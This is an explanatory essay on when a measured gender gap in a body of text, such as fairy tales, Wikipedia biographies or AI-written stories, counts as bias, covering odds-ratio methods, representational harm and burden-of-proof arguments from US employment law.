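# When a measured gender gap in a body of text should be called bias

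## What a gender gap in text is, and what calling it bias adds

A gender gap in text is a measured difference between the female and male people or characters in a body of writing. Researchers have measured such gaps in novels, newspapers, encyclopedias, children's books and, more recently, AI-written stories. For example, *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used software to identify 33,577 events involving a female or male character in 278 fairy tales. Male characters accounted for 69% of those events and female characters for 31%.

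The 69% figure alone doesn't settle whether the gap is bias. The figure is a fact about the tales, assuming the software processed them correctly, but "bias" is usually an accusation, which requires at least one further premise about what the tales ought to look like. Two people can agree on the number and still disagree about that premise.

### What there is to count

A corpus is a collection of texts gathered for analysis, such as the 278 tales, all of Wikipedia's biographies, or a year of a newspaper's front pages. Social scientists have long studied such collections by content analysis, which means sorting units of text into categories by written rules and then counting or interpreting the results. Software can now do much of the sorting, so a small team can analyze thousands of stories.

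Researchers measure gender gaps in text using quite different units. Some count characters. Toro Isaza and colleagues cite an earlier study of pre-modern English literature in which male characters outnumbered female ones by 8 to 5. Others count pronouns, first names, quotations (whom a newspaper quotes and how often), descriptive words, or verbs, noting who performed each action and who was acted on.

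These counts measure different things. The 69% is a share of events, not of characters, so it depends on both how many male characters there are and how much each one does. A collection with equal numbers of male and female characters could produce the same figure if the male characters did more, and so could one where every character did the same amount but more of them were male.

The size of a gap also depends on the denominator. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) complete 23,800 very short stories about a talking animal whose gender the prompt left open. On average, 40.6% of the stories used "he" for the animal, 38.2% used a neutral pronoun such as "it", 19% used no pronoun, and 2.2% used "she". Feminine animals appear in 2.2% of all the stories, or about 5% of those that give the animal a gender. Both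 figures are correct, and which one to report depends on whether "it" counts as an answer to the question of the animal's gender or as a way of not answering.

### Presence and portrayal

The animal stories have a presence gap, a difference in how often each gender appears. A portrayal gap is a difference in what each gender does, what is done to it, or how it is described. Toro Isaza and colleagues give an example from earlier work on celebrities' Wikipedia pages: women's marriages were more often linked with their careers, while men's marriages appeared in their personal history. An encyclopedia could have equal numbers of biographies of women and men and still have that gap.

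Closing the gap in how often women appear need not close the gap in which jobs they hold. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models for the opening of a story about a character in a given job, 75 times for each of 106 jobs. Women typically made up between 65% and a little over 80% of the main characters, so they were not underrepresented overall. The researchers also ranked the jobs from most male to most female in the stories and compared that order with two others, one from US labor statistics and one from people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. For all ten models, the order in the stories was closer to the ratings than to the labor statistics.

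The margin was not huge, ranging from about 0.03 to 0.12 depending on the model. These figures are on Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings on which 1 means an identical order. Still, the models put women into most jobs while keeping much of the familiar ranking of jobs by how strongly they are seen as women's jobs. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues found something similar in AI-written biographies and personas for 63 occupations. Women outnumbered men on average, but the words that distinguished women's descriptions from men's still carried stereotypes.

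OpenAI's GPT-4o was included in both the animal test and the job test. It wrote mostly women when the character had a job, but it wrote feminine animals in under 4% of stories. A gender gap measured in its output therefore describes the particular corpus someone had it produce, not its writing in general.

### Two kinds of harm

People who study the fairness of software usually divide the harms it can do into two kinds. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) say that a system does allocative harm when it withholds an opportunity or a resource from certain groups, and representational harm when it reinforces the subordination of some groups along lines of identity such as race, class or gender. A hiring program that marks down women's applications does allocative harm. An image search that returns more men than women for "doctor", an example in *Taxonomizing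 and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), may do representational harm by narrowing people's idea of who doctors are, even though it doesn't directly deny anyone a job. Fairy tales don't allocate jobs or loans, so any complaint about a gender gap in them is representational.

The distinction dates from 2017. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* credits it to work that year by Solon Barocas and co-authors. Kate Crawford, a cofounder of the AI Now Institute, presented it in a keynote at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, as recorded in the institute's *The Trouble with Bias*. According to *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Crawford's list of representational harms consists of stereotyping, denigration, failures of recognition, under-representation, and "ex-nomination", in which a dominant group is treated as the norm and so goes unnamed. Counts of women and men bear mostly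 on stereotyping and under-representation.

Stereotyping, as usually defined, involves a fixed and overgeneralized belief about a group. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) includes positive and neutral generalizations, so "women are naturally caring" qualifies. The paper also distinguishes what a piece of language does, such as characterizing all women as alike, from its effect in the world, which is that it helps reinforce a harmful social hierarchy. It uses the word "harm" only for the effect. This distinction matters for word counts, which describe the text but don't measure its effect in the world.

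Under-representation is harder to pin down, since "under" already implies a comparison. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, work through what the comparison needs. ("NLP" is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) For an absence to count as erasure, on their account, someone has to say:

- who or what is missing or played down, and from which text
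- what knowledge the text ought to reflect
- what unjust or otherwise undesirable pattern the absence helps to reproduce
- what better version of the text would reproduce less of it

A translation can't erase a fact that the original never contained, but a meeting summary might erase an employee's contribution by leaving it out, if a good summary would have mentioned everybody.

Whether the gender gap in the fairy tales should be called bias depends on what the collection is for. If an archive wants the tales as nineteenth-century collectors wrote them down, a 31% share for female characters may be faithful, and adding more heroines would make it a worse archive. But a publisher choosing bedtime stories for children this year has a better alternative, which is to pick different stories, so the 31% is a result of the publisher's choice.

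Stereotyping and under-representation also overlap. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) points out that stereotyping often reflects repeated over- and under-representation. One story about a male surgeon stereotypes nobody, but four hundred stories about surgeons, none of them women, start to suggest that surgeons are men, even though no single sentence states it.

### Three meanings of "bias"

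Sometimes "bias" means only that two groups have different numbers. Toro Isaza and colleagues, for example, call a type of event biased toward whichever gender has significantly higher odds of taking part in it, even when the difference contradicts the stereotype.

Sometimes "bias" means a departure from a standard. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, take this as the basic meaning and stress that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Statistical bias is a departure of this kind. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose estimated delivery times are consistently a few hours too early. The standard is the true delivery time, and no social group is involved. But the standard can also be moral or legal. Danks and London point to US aerospace engineering, where 7.8% of the workforce were women, and to speech and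 language pathology, where 97% were. Both professions depart from the makeup of the population. Whether either departs from a moral standard depends on what the standard is and on facts beyond the percentages. They think the low share of women in aerospace engineering is more likely to reflect discrimination, given the history of discrimination against women at work, but they leave open the possibility that something unfair keeps men out of speech pathology.

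Sometimes, probably most often outside universities, "bias" means unfair or harmful treatment. Crawford's keynote stressed the difference between this meaning and the technical one. Gizmodo reported it as a contrast between bias as an error in estimation or sampling and bias as a system's different impact on different populations. Barocas and colleagues mostly avoid the word for objectionable disparities because its meaning varies by field. They ask instead whether a disparity is justified and whether it is harmful. Their example is Amazon's free same-day delivery. A 2016 investigation found that in many US cities, the share of White residents whose neighborhood qualified was more than double the share of Black residents. Barocas and colleagues remark that there would have been no similar outcry if Amazon had favored ZIP codes ending in an odd digit. The arithmetic could be identical in both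 cases, but the racial disparity has a history of segregation behind it.

Because "bias" has three meanings, it is easy to switch between them without noticing. Male characters take part in 69% of the events in the fairy tales. Someone might infer that the tales are biased toward male characters, then that they are biased, and then that they treat women unfairly. "Biased toward male characters" can mean nothing more than the 69%, but dropping the last three words turns the description into something like a verdict, and the final step adds an accusation of unfairness without new evidence. The argument is missing a premise, perhaps that stories for children should give girls as much to do as boys. That premise is reasonable, and many parents would accept it, but it has to be stated before anyone else can dispute it. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, in *Language (Technology) is Power*, call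 the analysis of bias "inherently normative" because it involves deciding what is good and what is harmful.

The least confusing policy is to call the measured difference a "gap" and to use "bias" only for a gap or pattern that fails a stated standard.

### The normative assumption

In the ethics statement of their paper, Toro Isaza and colleagues explicitly assume that any "substantial, measured numerical difference between two groups" in a story is "indicative of bias". They treat a large enough difference between the numbers for women and men as a sign that something is wrong, but they don't say there how large it must be. "Indicative" is a fairly careful word, because it leaves room for a gap that turns out to be innocent.

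They caution that people can use numerical measures to obscure nuance and to dismiss concerns about harmful portrayal. A tally of marriages, for instance, counts a princess whose father gives her away as a prize the same as one who runs off with the gardener. And a company whose model writes 70% female characters could cite that figure in reply to a complaint about *how* the model writes women. The figure would be accurate but wouldn't address the complaint.

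So gaps and bias can come apart in both directions. The examples below are invented, and each one depends on the standard it mentions.

| | Bias | No bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap** | A reading series for six-year-olds has 80 boy heroes and 20 girl heroes. The publisher had promised equal numbers. | The log of a 1943 submarine patrol names 61 men and no women. A log should record who was aboard, and this one does. |
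| **No gap** | A textbook chapter on a parliament that barred women shows ten women and ten men debating in the chamber. A history book should be accurate, and this one hides the exclusion. | A phrasebook gives its female and male speakers equal numbers of lines and the same errands. Learners need useful sentences, and they get them. |

If the submarine had no women aboard because the navy excluded them, that may have been unjust, but the complaint is against the navy, not the log. Adding invented women to the log would only make the injustice harder to see. The textbook has that fault, and it's the easiest of the four cases to miss because a researcher who counts the people in the picture will find ten men and ten women and look no further.

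Anyone holding a number like 69%, and wondering whether to call it bias, has several things to check:

1. How did the researchers get from the texts to the number, and from the number to the word "bias"?
2. Should a gap count as bias until someone shows otherwise, or does the burden run the other way?
3. Is the gap in the texts at all, or did the software or the counting rules create it?
4. What would an unbiased version of these texts look like: equal shares, the shares in the real world, or what human writers produce?
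5. Could something other than gender, such as a character's occupation, account for the difference?
6. Does the pattern harm anyone, and could it do so even if the numbers were equal?
7. What does a person notice on reading the texts that the categories left out?

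## How a study of 278 fairy tales turned counts into findings of bias

The 278 fairy tales come from FairytaleQA, a dataset built to test how well children and software understand stories, not to study gender. To build it, Xu, Ritchie and colleagues searched Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly older books, for "fairytale" and took the stories with the most downloads (*Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them*, 2022). They then dropped any story at a tenth-grade reading level or above and modernized a few words such as "ere". The resulting collection is heavily northern European. Toro Isaza and colleagues count 84 Scandinavian tales, 45 Celtic, two African and one Indian.

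Toro Isaza and colleagues became interested in gender later, when they noticed how often the same stereotypes came up as education specialists wrote roughly 10,000 questions on the tales. They built the software partly to find out how far this impression from reading held.

### From sentences to chains of events

Toro Isaza and colleagues first used BookNLP, a program for analyzing fiction, to find the characters in each story. In an invented sentence such as "The girl washed the prince's shirt, and he kissed her," the program should work out that "he" is the prince and "her" is the girl. This matching is called coreference resolution. Each character is also labeled female, male or unknown. "Unknown" covers both characters who have no gender and those whose gender the story never gives. The software tends to read "them" as a plural, so it can't pick out non-binary characters.

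A different program, AllenNLP, picks out the verbs and works out who did what to whom. A character is the agent of an event if she is the subject of the verb, and the patient if she is its direct object. The girl is the agent of the washing. The prince is the agent of the kiss and the girl is its patient, so the kiss is part of both their stories.

Many verbs in a tale add little to the plot, so the researchers filtered out auxiliary verbs and generic events and favored verbs that were unusually frequent in that story. They then ordered the remaining events with ECONET, a model that predicts which of two events happened first. Where ECONET had no clear prediction, they used the order in the text. This gave each character a chain of events, which for the girl consists of washing something and receiving a kiss.

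The tales contain 1,431 different event verbs, many of which appear only a few times, so comparing them one by one would reveal little. The researchers sorted the verbs into 172 types, using an extended version of VerbNet, a database that groups English verbs by meaning. They separated opposites, such as obeying and disobeying, and created new classes to match traditional gender stereotypes. For example, they classed washing as a domestic event, under cleaning, and kissing as an intimate event.

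They picked out 16 classes because older research on stereotypes links them to one gender:

- **Stereotypically female:** emotion, passivity, submission, helping, domestic work, intimacy, crying
- **Stereotypically male:** knowledge, activity, defiance, authority, harming, business, success or failure, battle, killing

These classes differ enormously in size. Knowledge has 1,564 events, while defiance has 21 and battle has 14.

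### The odds ratio

Male characters take part in 69% of all the events, so they will probably lead in raw counts of almost anything, including activities that are no more typical of them than of women. To get around this, Toro Isaza and colleagues used the odds ratio, following Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*. For a type of event *e*, the formula is:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{m_e / (M - m_e)}{f_e / (F - f_e)}$$

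Here $m_e$ is the number of events of that type involving male characters and $M$ is the number of all events involving male characters. $f_e$ and $F$ are the same two numbers for female characters. The top of the fraction is the odds that a male character's event is of type *e*, and the bottom is the odds for a female character's event. A result of 1 means no difference. Above 1, the event leans male, and below 1 it leans female. (For events that lean female, the fairy-tale study turns the fraction over, so that its figures for both genders are above 1.)

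Suppose that 80 of 23,168 male events and 10 of 10,409 female events are killings. The totals are roughly the study's own, but the killing counts are invented. The ratio of the raw counts is 8 to 1. The odds of a killing are 80 to 23,088, or about 0.0035, for male events and 10 to 10,399, or about 0.00096, for female events, so the odds ratio is about 3.6.

The figure falls from 8 to 3.6 because male characters have about 2.2 times as many events of every kind. If killing followed that overall split, male characters would commit about 62 of 90 killings and female characters about 28. The odds ratio would then be 1, even though male characters did more than twice as much killing. The odds ratio therefore measures the portrayal gap after removing the presence gap, and anyone interested in both would also need to report the male share of all events, 69%.

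The odds ratio compares shares of events, not of characters. Suppose each of the 90 killings has a different killer, and the tales contain 800 male and 400 female characters. Then 10% of the men and 2.5% of the women are killers, so a man is four times as likely to be one. If there were 1,000 women instead, 1% of them would be killers, and a man would be ten times as likely to be one. The odds ratio is 3.6 in both cases because its formula doesn't include the number of characters. Strictly, an odds ratio of four for killing means that killing makes up about four times as large a share of the events in male characters' stories as in female characters'. Toro Isaza and colleagues put this a little loosely when they say that male characters are four times more likely to be involved in a killing.

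The odds ratio formula can fail for rare events. If twelve battles involve male characters and none involve female ones, it divides by zero. To avoid this, the study applies the Haldane-Anscombe correction, which *The genetic vulnerability to cisplatin ototoxicity* describes, in a medical setting, as adding 0.5 to all four counts. With the totals above, twelve battles to none then gives an odds ratio of about 11. Because the counts are so small, a single battle with a female character would make the correction unnecessary and roughly halve the ratio, to about 5.4.

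The researchers used bootstrapping to see how much the results depended on which tales were in the collection. They drew 278 tales at random from the 278, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tales came up more than once and others not at all. They did this 1,000 times and recalculated every odds ratio each time. The spread of the results gives a 95% confidence interval for each ratio, and the researchers counted a difference as statistically significant if the interval didn't include 1. Drawing whole tales was sensible because events within a tale aren't independent, and one violent story can contain many killings. But the method assumes the 278 tales are a fair sample of all fairy tales, and Toro Isaza and colleagues concede that popular, freely available stories may not be representative.

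### The same measure on Wikipedia

Sun and Peng had used the odds ratio on celebrities' Wikipedia pages. Their corpus was 7,854 passages from the "Career" and "Personal Life" sections, covering eight occupations, and they compared equal numbers of women and men within an occupation. Divorce, marriage and wedding were among the five events most distinctive of women writers' Career sections. The five for men were argue, election, protest, rise and shoot. The pattern didn't hold for women artists, whose top Career events were paint, exhibit, include, return and teach.

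Their best evidence is Wikipedia's treatment of one marriage, between the actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers. The couple eloped in 1930, and the marriage was annulled the following year. Wikipedia described it under Career on her page and under Personal Life on his. Because both pages describe the same marriage, the event itself can't explain the difference.

Sun and Peng define gender bias as "the asymmetric association of events with females and males", which they say may lead to stereotypes. That definition alone would count any difference as bias. But they also recommend that editors put marriages under Personal Life and awards under Career, whatever the person's gender, and the page on Loretta Young doesn't meet that standard. The fairy-tale study adopted their measure, but there is no comparable rule for who should do what in a fairy tale.

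### What the counts showed

Toro Isaza and colleagues tested 257 combinations of event type and role, such as "killing, as agent", leaving out any that occurred fewer than five times. Of these, 14% (about 36) leaned significantly male and 11% (about 28) significantly female. With so many tests, some of these differences will have come up by chance. The other three quarters showed no significant difference, which is easy to forget when reading the list of the most lopsided combinations.

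| What the character does | Leans | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Fits the stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming (comb, brush, plait) | Female | 5.0 | 2.5 to 11.5 | Yes |
| Cleaning | Female | 3.9 | 2.0 to 7.3 | Yes |
| Cooking | Female | 2.9 | 2.1 to 3.9 | Yes |
| Failing | Male | 11.0 | 4.1 to 11.5 | Yes |
| Fighting battles | Male | 8.5 | 2.1 to 9.1 | Yes |
| Killing | Male | 6.6 | 4.0 to 25.0 | Yes |
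| Defying authority | Female | 6.7 | 2.2 to 24.4 | No |

Failing fits the male stereotype because the stereotype is about competing, whether or not the hero wins. Other differences were smaller. Events involving emotion leaned slightly female, and those involving knowledge showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest this may be because they defined the knowledge class too broadly and included every "think". Some results depended on whether a character was the agent or the patient of the verb. Female characters were more often the patients of verbs like "marry" and "love", by a factor of about three, but also more often the agents of hugging and kissing, by a factor of 1.8.

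The study's main novelty was that it examined the order of events as well as their frequency. Dakuo Wang, who wrote it with Toro Isaza and colleagues, explained why order matters using two characters who both marry and live happily ever after, but only after different events. One is rescued, while the other kills the monster and saves the princess.

To measure this, the researchers dropped talking, traveling and similar filler from the chains and looked at pairs of neighboring events. They had 327 pairs that occurred at least five times. Based on what came before a given event, 13.4% of pairs leaned male and 6.4% female; based on what came after, 12.8% and 6.4% did. So about a fifth of two-event sequences differed by gender. For example, getting, giving or keeping something showed no gender difference on its own, but when a character did it right after cleaning, the odds ratio was 12.4 toward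 female characters. Counting single events would miss this pattern. Any single sequence is weak evidence, though, since three quarters of them occur 11 times or fewer in the whole collection.

, since three quarters of them occur 11 times or fewer in the whole collection.

### A second count of fairy tales

The other large computational study of fairy tales, *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022), reached similar conclusions after analyzing 624 tales with the same odds ratio. The researchers gave each character the gender of most pronouns referring to it and broke ties at random.

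In a separate collection, 4,405 characters were male and 2,125 were female, so 67% were male. That is close to the male share of events in the 278 tales, 69%, which suggests that male characters account for most events mainly because there are more of them, not because each one does more. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two collections and the counting rules differ.

The studies' findings also match on much of the portrayal. In the 624 tales, the twenty most female verbs included spin, comb, bake and clean, while the male list included shoot, hit and destroy. The denominator matters here too. "Marry" occurred 223 times with male characters and 195 times with female ones, but relative to the number of characters of each gender, it was nearly twice as common for women.

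The claim about the order of events matches the data less closely. Zhou and colleagues write that women weep and men kill before they marry. Their lists of the five most distinctive events before marriage include "cry" for women but not "kill" for men, whose five are "know", "say", "get", "come" and "read".

This is weaker confirmation than two separate studies would normally provide. Both teams included the computer scientist Nanyun Peng, used BookNLP, and took Project Gutenberg tales from the FairytaleQA project. Both collections have exactly 28 Chinese and 24 Native American tales, so they probably share many stories. Any errors BookNLP makes on those stories will appear in both studies.

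### Helpful sons and disobedient daughters

Toro Isaza and colleagues point out two results that ran against the stereotypes. The first is that helping was more associated with male characters. They write that male characters in the tales often support their parents, particularly their mothers, or help someone with a quest.

The way the researchers sorted the verbs may explain part of this. They included aid, cure, nurse and warn in a helping class, but put comfort, console and care in a domestic class. Zhou and colleagues, who didn't use that scheme, list "soothe" among their twenty most female verbs. If comforting someone counted as helping, the male lean might shrink or disappear.

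The other surprise is defying authority, a class of events with verbs such as disobey, resist and rebel. The odds ratio for female characters is 6.8 in the study's text and 6.7 in its appendix, the largest for any female event. But the class has only 21 events, so a ratio of that size means roughly fifteen acts of defiance by female characters and five by male ones. The interval is therefore wide, though even its lower end, 2.2, is a sizable difference. The researchers attribute the result to a common plot in which a daughter disobeys her parents, and they cite a Japanese and a Native American tale as examples.

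Other results in the appendix don't fit the stereotypes well. Frightening people, which the scheme treats as a kind of harm, skewed female by a factor of 5.6. Male characters were hurt or tied up more often than female characters, contrary to the image of the captive princess.

The study calls all of these differences bias. It describes helping as "biased towards male characters", just as cleaning was biased toward female ones. This follows from the "normative assumption" in its ethics statement that any "substantial" difference is bias. In practice, "substantial" seems to mean statistically significant, which isn't quite the same. Hugging and kissing qualified with an odds ratio of 1.8, but a much larger ratio for a rarer event could fail to.

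If the software read the tales correctly, cleaning makes up about four times as large a share of female characters' events as of male characters', and defiance makes up nearly seven times as large a share. Neither number implies that anything is wrong with the tales. That conclusion depends on the assumption that a gender gap is bias, which leads to the same verdict whether a girl scrubs the floor or refuses to.

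People who object to the cleaning usually worry specifically that a girl who hears many such stories will conclude that housework is her job. That worry doesn't apply to defiance, and a parent who has it might well want more disobedient daughters in the stories. But an editor who treated every gap as a fault would have to cut some of those daughters, or add disobedient sons, until the odds ratio fell to 1.

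There could still be something wrong with how the tales treat defiance. Female characters were also punished, disowned or rebuked more often than male characters, by a factor of 3.5 (interval 1.1 to 9.5). Perhaps the tales present disobedience as a fault that girls suffer for. The counts don't show whether the daughters who disobey are the ones who suffer for it, and finding out means reading the stories. The researchers seem to accept this, since they say they want to supplement qualitative analysis, not replace it.

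The assumption is easier to defend for the use they had in mind. Wang described a tool like a spellchecker that would flag things in a draft that the writer "may or may not want to check". If it flagged a disobedient daughter, the writer could look at the scene and keep it. But most people who come across a published finding that a quarter of event types show "significant gender bias" won't check the individual events.

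In a later paper, *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) compared bedtime stories that AI models wrote for sons and for daughters. Instead of using one word for every difference, they distinguish mere variation, variation that matches a stereotype, and a restriction of the opportunities that the stories show to a child. They argue that word counts can establish the first two, but that showing a restriction takes further evidence about how the stories work. By that scheme, both the cleaning and the defiance in the fairy tales are variation, but only the cleaning matches a stereotype.

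## Should a gap count as bias until shown otherwise?

The fairy-tale study's normative assumption, that a substantial gender gap is a sign of bias, puts the burden of proof on anyone defending the tales. They must explain why cleaning makes up so much more of the female characters' stories. Without the assumption, critics must show what is wrong with that difference. Often neither side has enough evidence to settle the matter, so the verdict depends mostly on which side has the burden of proof.

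Presuming that a gap is bias could mean presuming that somebody's unfair preference produced it, or that the text falls short of how it ought to treat women and men, whatever the cause. Most of the debate about burdens of proof comes from employment, where people argue mainly about the cause, since nearly everyone agrees that an employer shouldn't reject women for being women. People disagree about how stories ought to treat women and men, so an argument that works against employers may need an extra step before it applies to fairy tales.

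### "No discrimination" as a default

Narayanan (2022) makes the best-developed case for a presumption of bias in a Princeton lecture, *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*. Narayanan starts with the fact that about 1% of Fortune 500 chief executives are Black. Quantitative researchers aren't supposed to conclude from this figure that the companies discriminate. They are supposed to say that perhaps Black people just aren't that interested in becoming CEOs. Their null hypothesis, which they assume until evidence overturns it, is that there is no discrimination. Narayanan argues that nothing in the scientific method dictates this choice, and that researchers could instead presume that a disparity comes from discrimination and leave the burden of proof with those who deny it.

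The lecture illustrates this with Covid vaccines. When the first variants spread, some scientists said there was no evidence that the vaccines worked against them. Others soon replied that there was no evidence that the vaccines worked any less well. Both statements were true, but they gave opposite impressions of whether vaccination was worthwhile.

The vaccine case also suggests how to choose a default. One reason for the new wording was a worry that people might refuse a vaccine that still worked. For the CEOs, Narayanan instead cites the great deal of other evidence of racial discrimination. The consequences of a mistake and the amount of other evidence both vary from case to case. A newspaper that wrongly calls a children's author sexist does more damage than a writing tool that wrongly flags a scene, which wastes a minute of the writer's time. So even someone who accepts the argument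 about CEOs doesn't have a general rule for gaps.

"Null hypothesis" also has a narrower meaning in statistics, which is easy to confuse with Narayanan's. The fairy-tale study used confidence intervals only to test whether each difference was more than chance. Narayanan's null hypothesis is about why the difference exists, and confidence intervals provide no evidence about that.

A presumption of bias can also be stronger or weaker. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of publishers whose editors favor boys have twice as many boy heroes as girl heroes on their lists, and that 20% of other publishers do too. If 20 publishers in 100 favor boys, 16 of them will have a lopsided list, and so will 16 of the other 80, so there is a 50% chance that a publisher with a lopsided list favors boys. If 50 in 100 favor boys, 40 of them and 10 of the others will have a lopsided list, and the chance rises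 to 80%. Two people who agree about the statistics may therefore draw different conclusions from the same list because they disagree about how common favoring boys has been in publishing.

### How a 2.5% preference becomes a sevenfold gap

Narayanan's second argument is that "prove it" can be an unreasonable demand even when discrimination is real. About 7% of the workforce of these large companies is Black, compared with 1% of the CEOs, which is a sevenfold drop. To explain it, the lecture uses a simple model in which it takes 20 years of good performance to rise from an entry-level job to CEO. With a review every quarter, that makes 80 reviews. Managers are slightly unfair, so that, other things being equal, a White employee's review is better by some fraction *x*. If the advantage compounds, the *x* that produces a sevenfold gap is:

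$$(1+x)^{80} = 7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 7^{1/80} - 1 \approx 0.025$$

That is only 2.5% per review (1.025 multiplied by itself 80 times is about 7.2). With two reviews a year instead of four, it would be 5% per review.

The result depends on the advantages compounding. If they added up instead, 80 advantages of 2.5% would come to 200%, or a threefold difference. Multiplying them makes sense if, for example, White employees are 2.5% more likely to pass each review and nobody who fails gets another try. In real careers people can get another try, so the true figure for *x* could well be larger.

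Narayanan estimates that detecting a 2.5% difference would take tens of thousands of performance reviews, which seems about right. If scores typically vary by 25% of their average and 7% of the reviews are of Black employees, a researcher needs about 12,000 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If scores vary by 40%, the number is about 31,000. A company with 10,000 employees would produce enough reviews in a year, but outsiders rarely see them. As Narayanan points out, the organizations under suspicion tend to be the ones that produce the data. Even the company would need a separate measure of how well people worked to tell unfair reviews from accurate ones.

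So a failure to find discrimination can be weak evidence that none exists. But any small, steady cause would compound in the same way, such as a difference in how many men and women want to move to headquarters for a promotion. The model shows that tiny acts of discrimination *could* produce the whole gap, not that they did. Narayanan thinks discrimination probably does explain it, but that belief has to rest on the other evidence.

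Narayanan would object to separating the two questions. The lecture describes inequality and discrimination as inseparable, and proposes viewing discrimination as the way inequality perpetuates itself. On that definition, a gap that keeps reproducing itself is discrimination, and there is no further cause to find. People who use "discrimination" to mean unfair treatment by somebody will think this answers a different question, but they may still agree with Narayanan that the way inequality persists deserves more study.

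Compounding could matter for stories too. A fairy tale passes through tellers, collectors, translators, editors, and readers whose downloads help decide which tales end up in a dataset. If events had once been evenly split between male and female characters, and each step raised the ratio of male to female events by 2.5%, the split would reach 69% to 31% after about 32 steps. Nobody would need a noticeable preference for male characters. This is only an illustration, and people might have favored something else, such as adventure stories, that happened to include more men. But it suggests that looking for a biased editor is a poor way to test whether bias shaped a tradition.

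### Shifting the burden in employment law

Narayanan recommends that researchers look at how US employment law handles incomplete evidence. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination at work based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. The Supreme Court ruled against the requirements even though lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. Lawyers call this kind of liability "disparate impact".

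Congress later wrote disparate impact into the statute. A case that gets as far as a trial has three steps, as set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The worker shows that a particular practice of the employer causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
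3. If the employer manages that, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Narayanan somewhat loosely describes the first step as showing something like an observed disparity, but the law requires more. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and its other workers mostly white. The Supreme Court held that these percentages weren't enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice responsible. Otherwise, employers could be liable for "the myriad of innocent causes" of an uneven workforce. In 1991 Congress overrode another part of the decision but left this requirement in place. So the legal framework isn't a precedent for presuming bias from a gap alone, because the burden shifts only after someone has connected the gap to something the employer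 does.

The three steps also work well for texts, and they don't require anyone to decide first whether gaps in general are bias. In the stories about talking animals, only 2.2% of the animals were "she". A critic can trace this to the language models, since the prompts left the animal's gender open. A company that sells such a model would then need to justify the gap by what the stories are for. It might say that readers expect a talking bear to be "he", but that is a weak reason. The critic could reply that a model that varied the pronoun would write equally good stories, and the company would probably lose. An archive of nineteenth-century tales would win at the second step, because its purpose is to preserve what the collectors wrote down.

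Courts have spent decades working out what counts as a business necessity, but there is no similar standard for what justifies a gap in fiction, so "the author wanted it that way" could excuse every gap or none.

Another argument for shifting the burden is that one side often holds the information. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defends disparate impact partly because AI hiring tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. A rejected applicant is unlikely to find out what went wrong, while the employer at least chose the tool. The argument also applies to a language model whose developer keeps the training data secret, but hardly to fairy tales in the public domain, which anyone can read.

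As of late 2026, the US federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability from civil rights enforcement, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) dropped its pending cases. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for effects alone. In its view, a disparity matters only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination, and workplace requirements should be presumed job-related until someone shows otherwise, which moves the default back toward the employer. By October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the White House was reviewing a proposal to rescind the guidelines.

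The EEOC also voted in July to propose that employers no longer have to report the gender and racial makeup of their workforces. Greene (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the public would then have less information about who holds top positions. If critics must prove that a gap is bias, they will find it harder to do so when nobody collects the numbers.

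The statute hasn't changed. The law firm Epstein Becker Green stresses in *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and that workers can still sue under federal law and many state laws. New York and New Jersey expanded their own versions in December 2025. In October the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on a related question, whether a group that says a race-neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The share of Asian American students at four selective Maryland schools fell after a change in policy, but they still got in at higher rates than the applicant pool as a whole. Whether they lost out depends on whether the baseline is their earlier share or the admission rate for all applicants.

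### If every text has a gap

Heriot (2020) argues against disparate impact liability in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*. Heriot says it's hard to think of a real job qualification that doesn't disadvantage some group. If each such disadvantage raises a presumption of illegality, an employer who picks one applicant over another for almost any reason is presumptively breaking the law.

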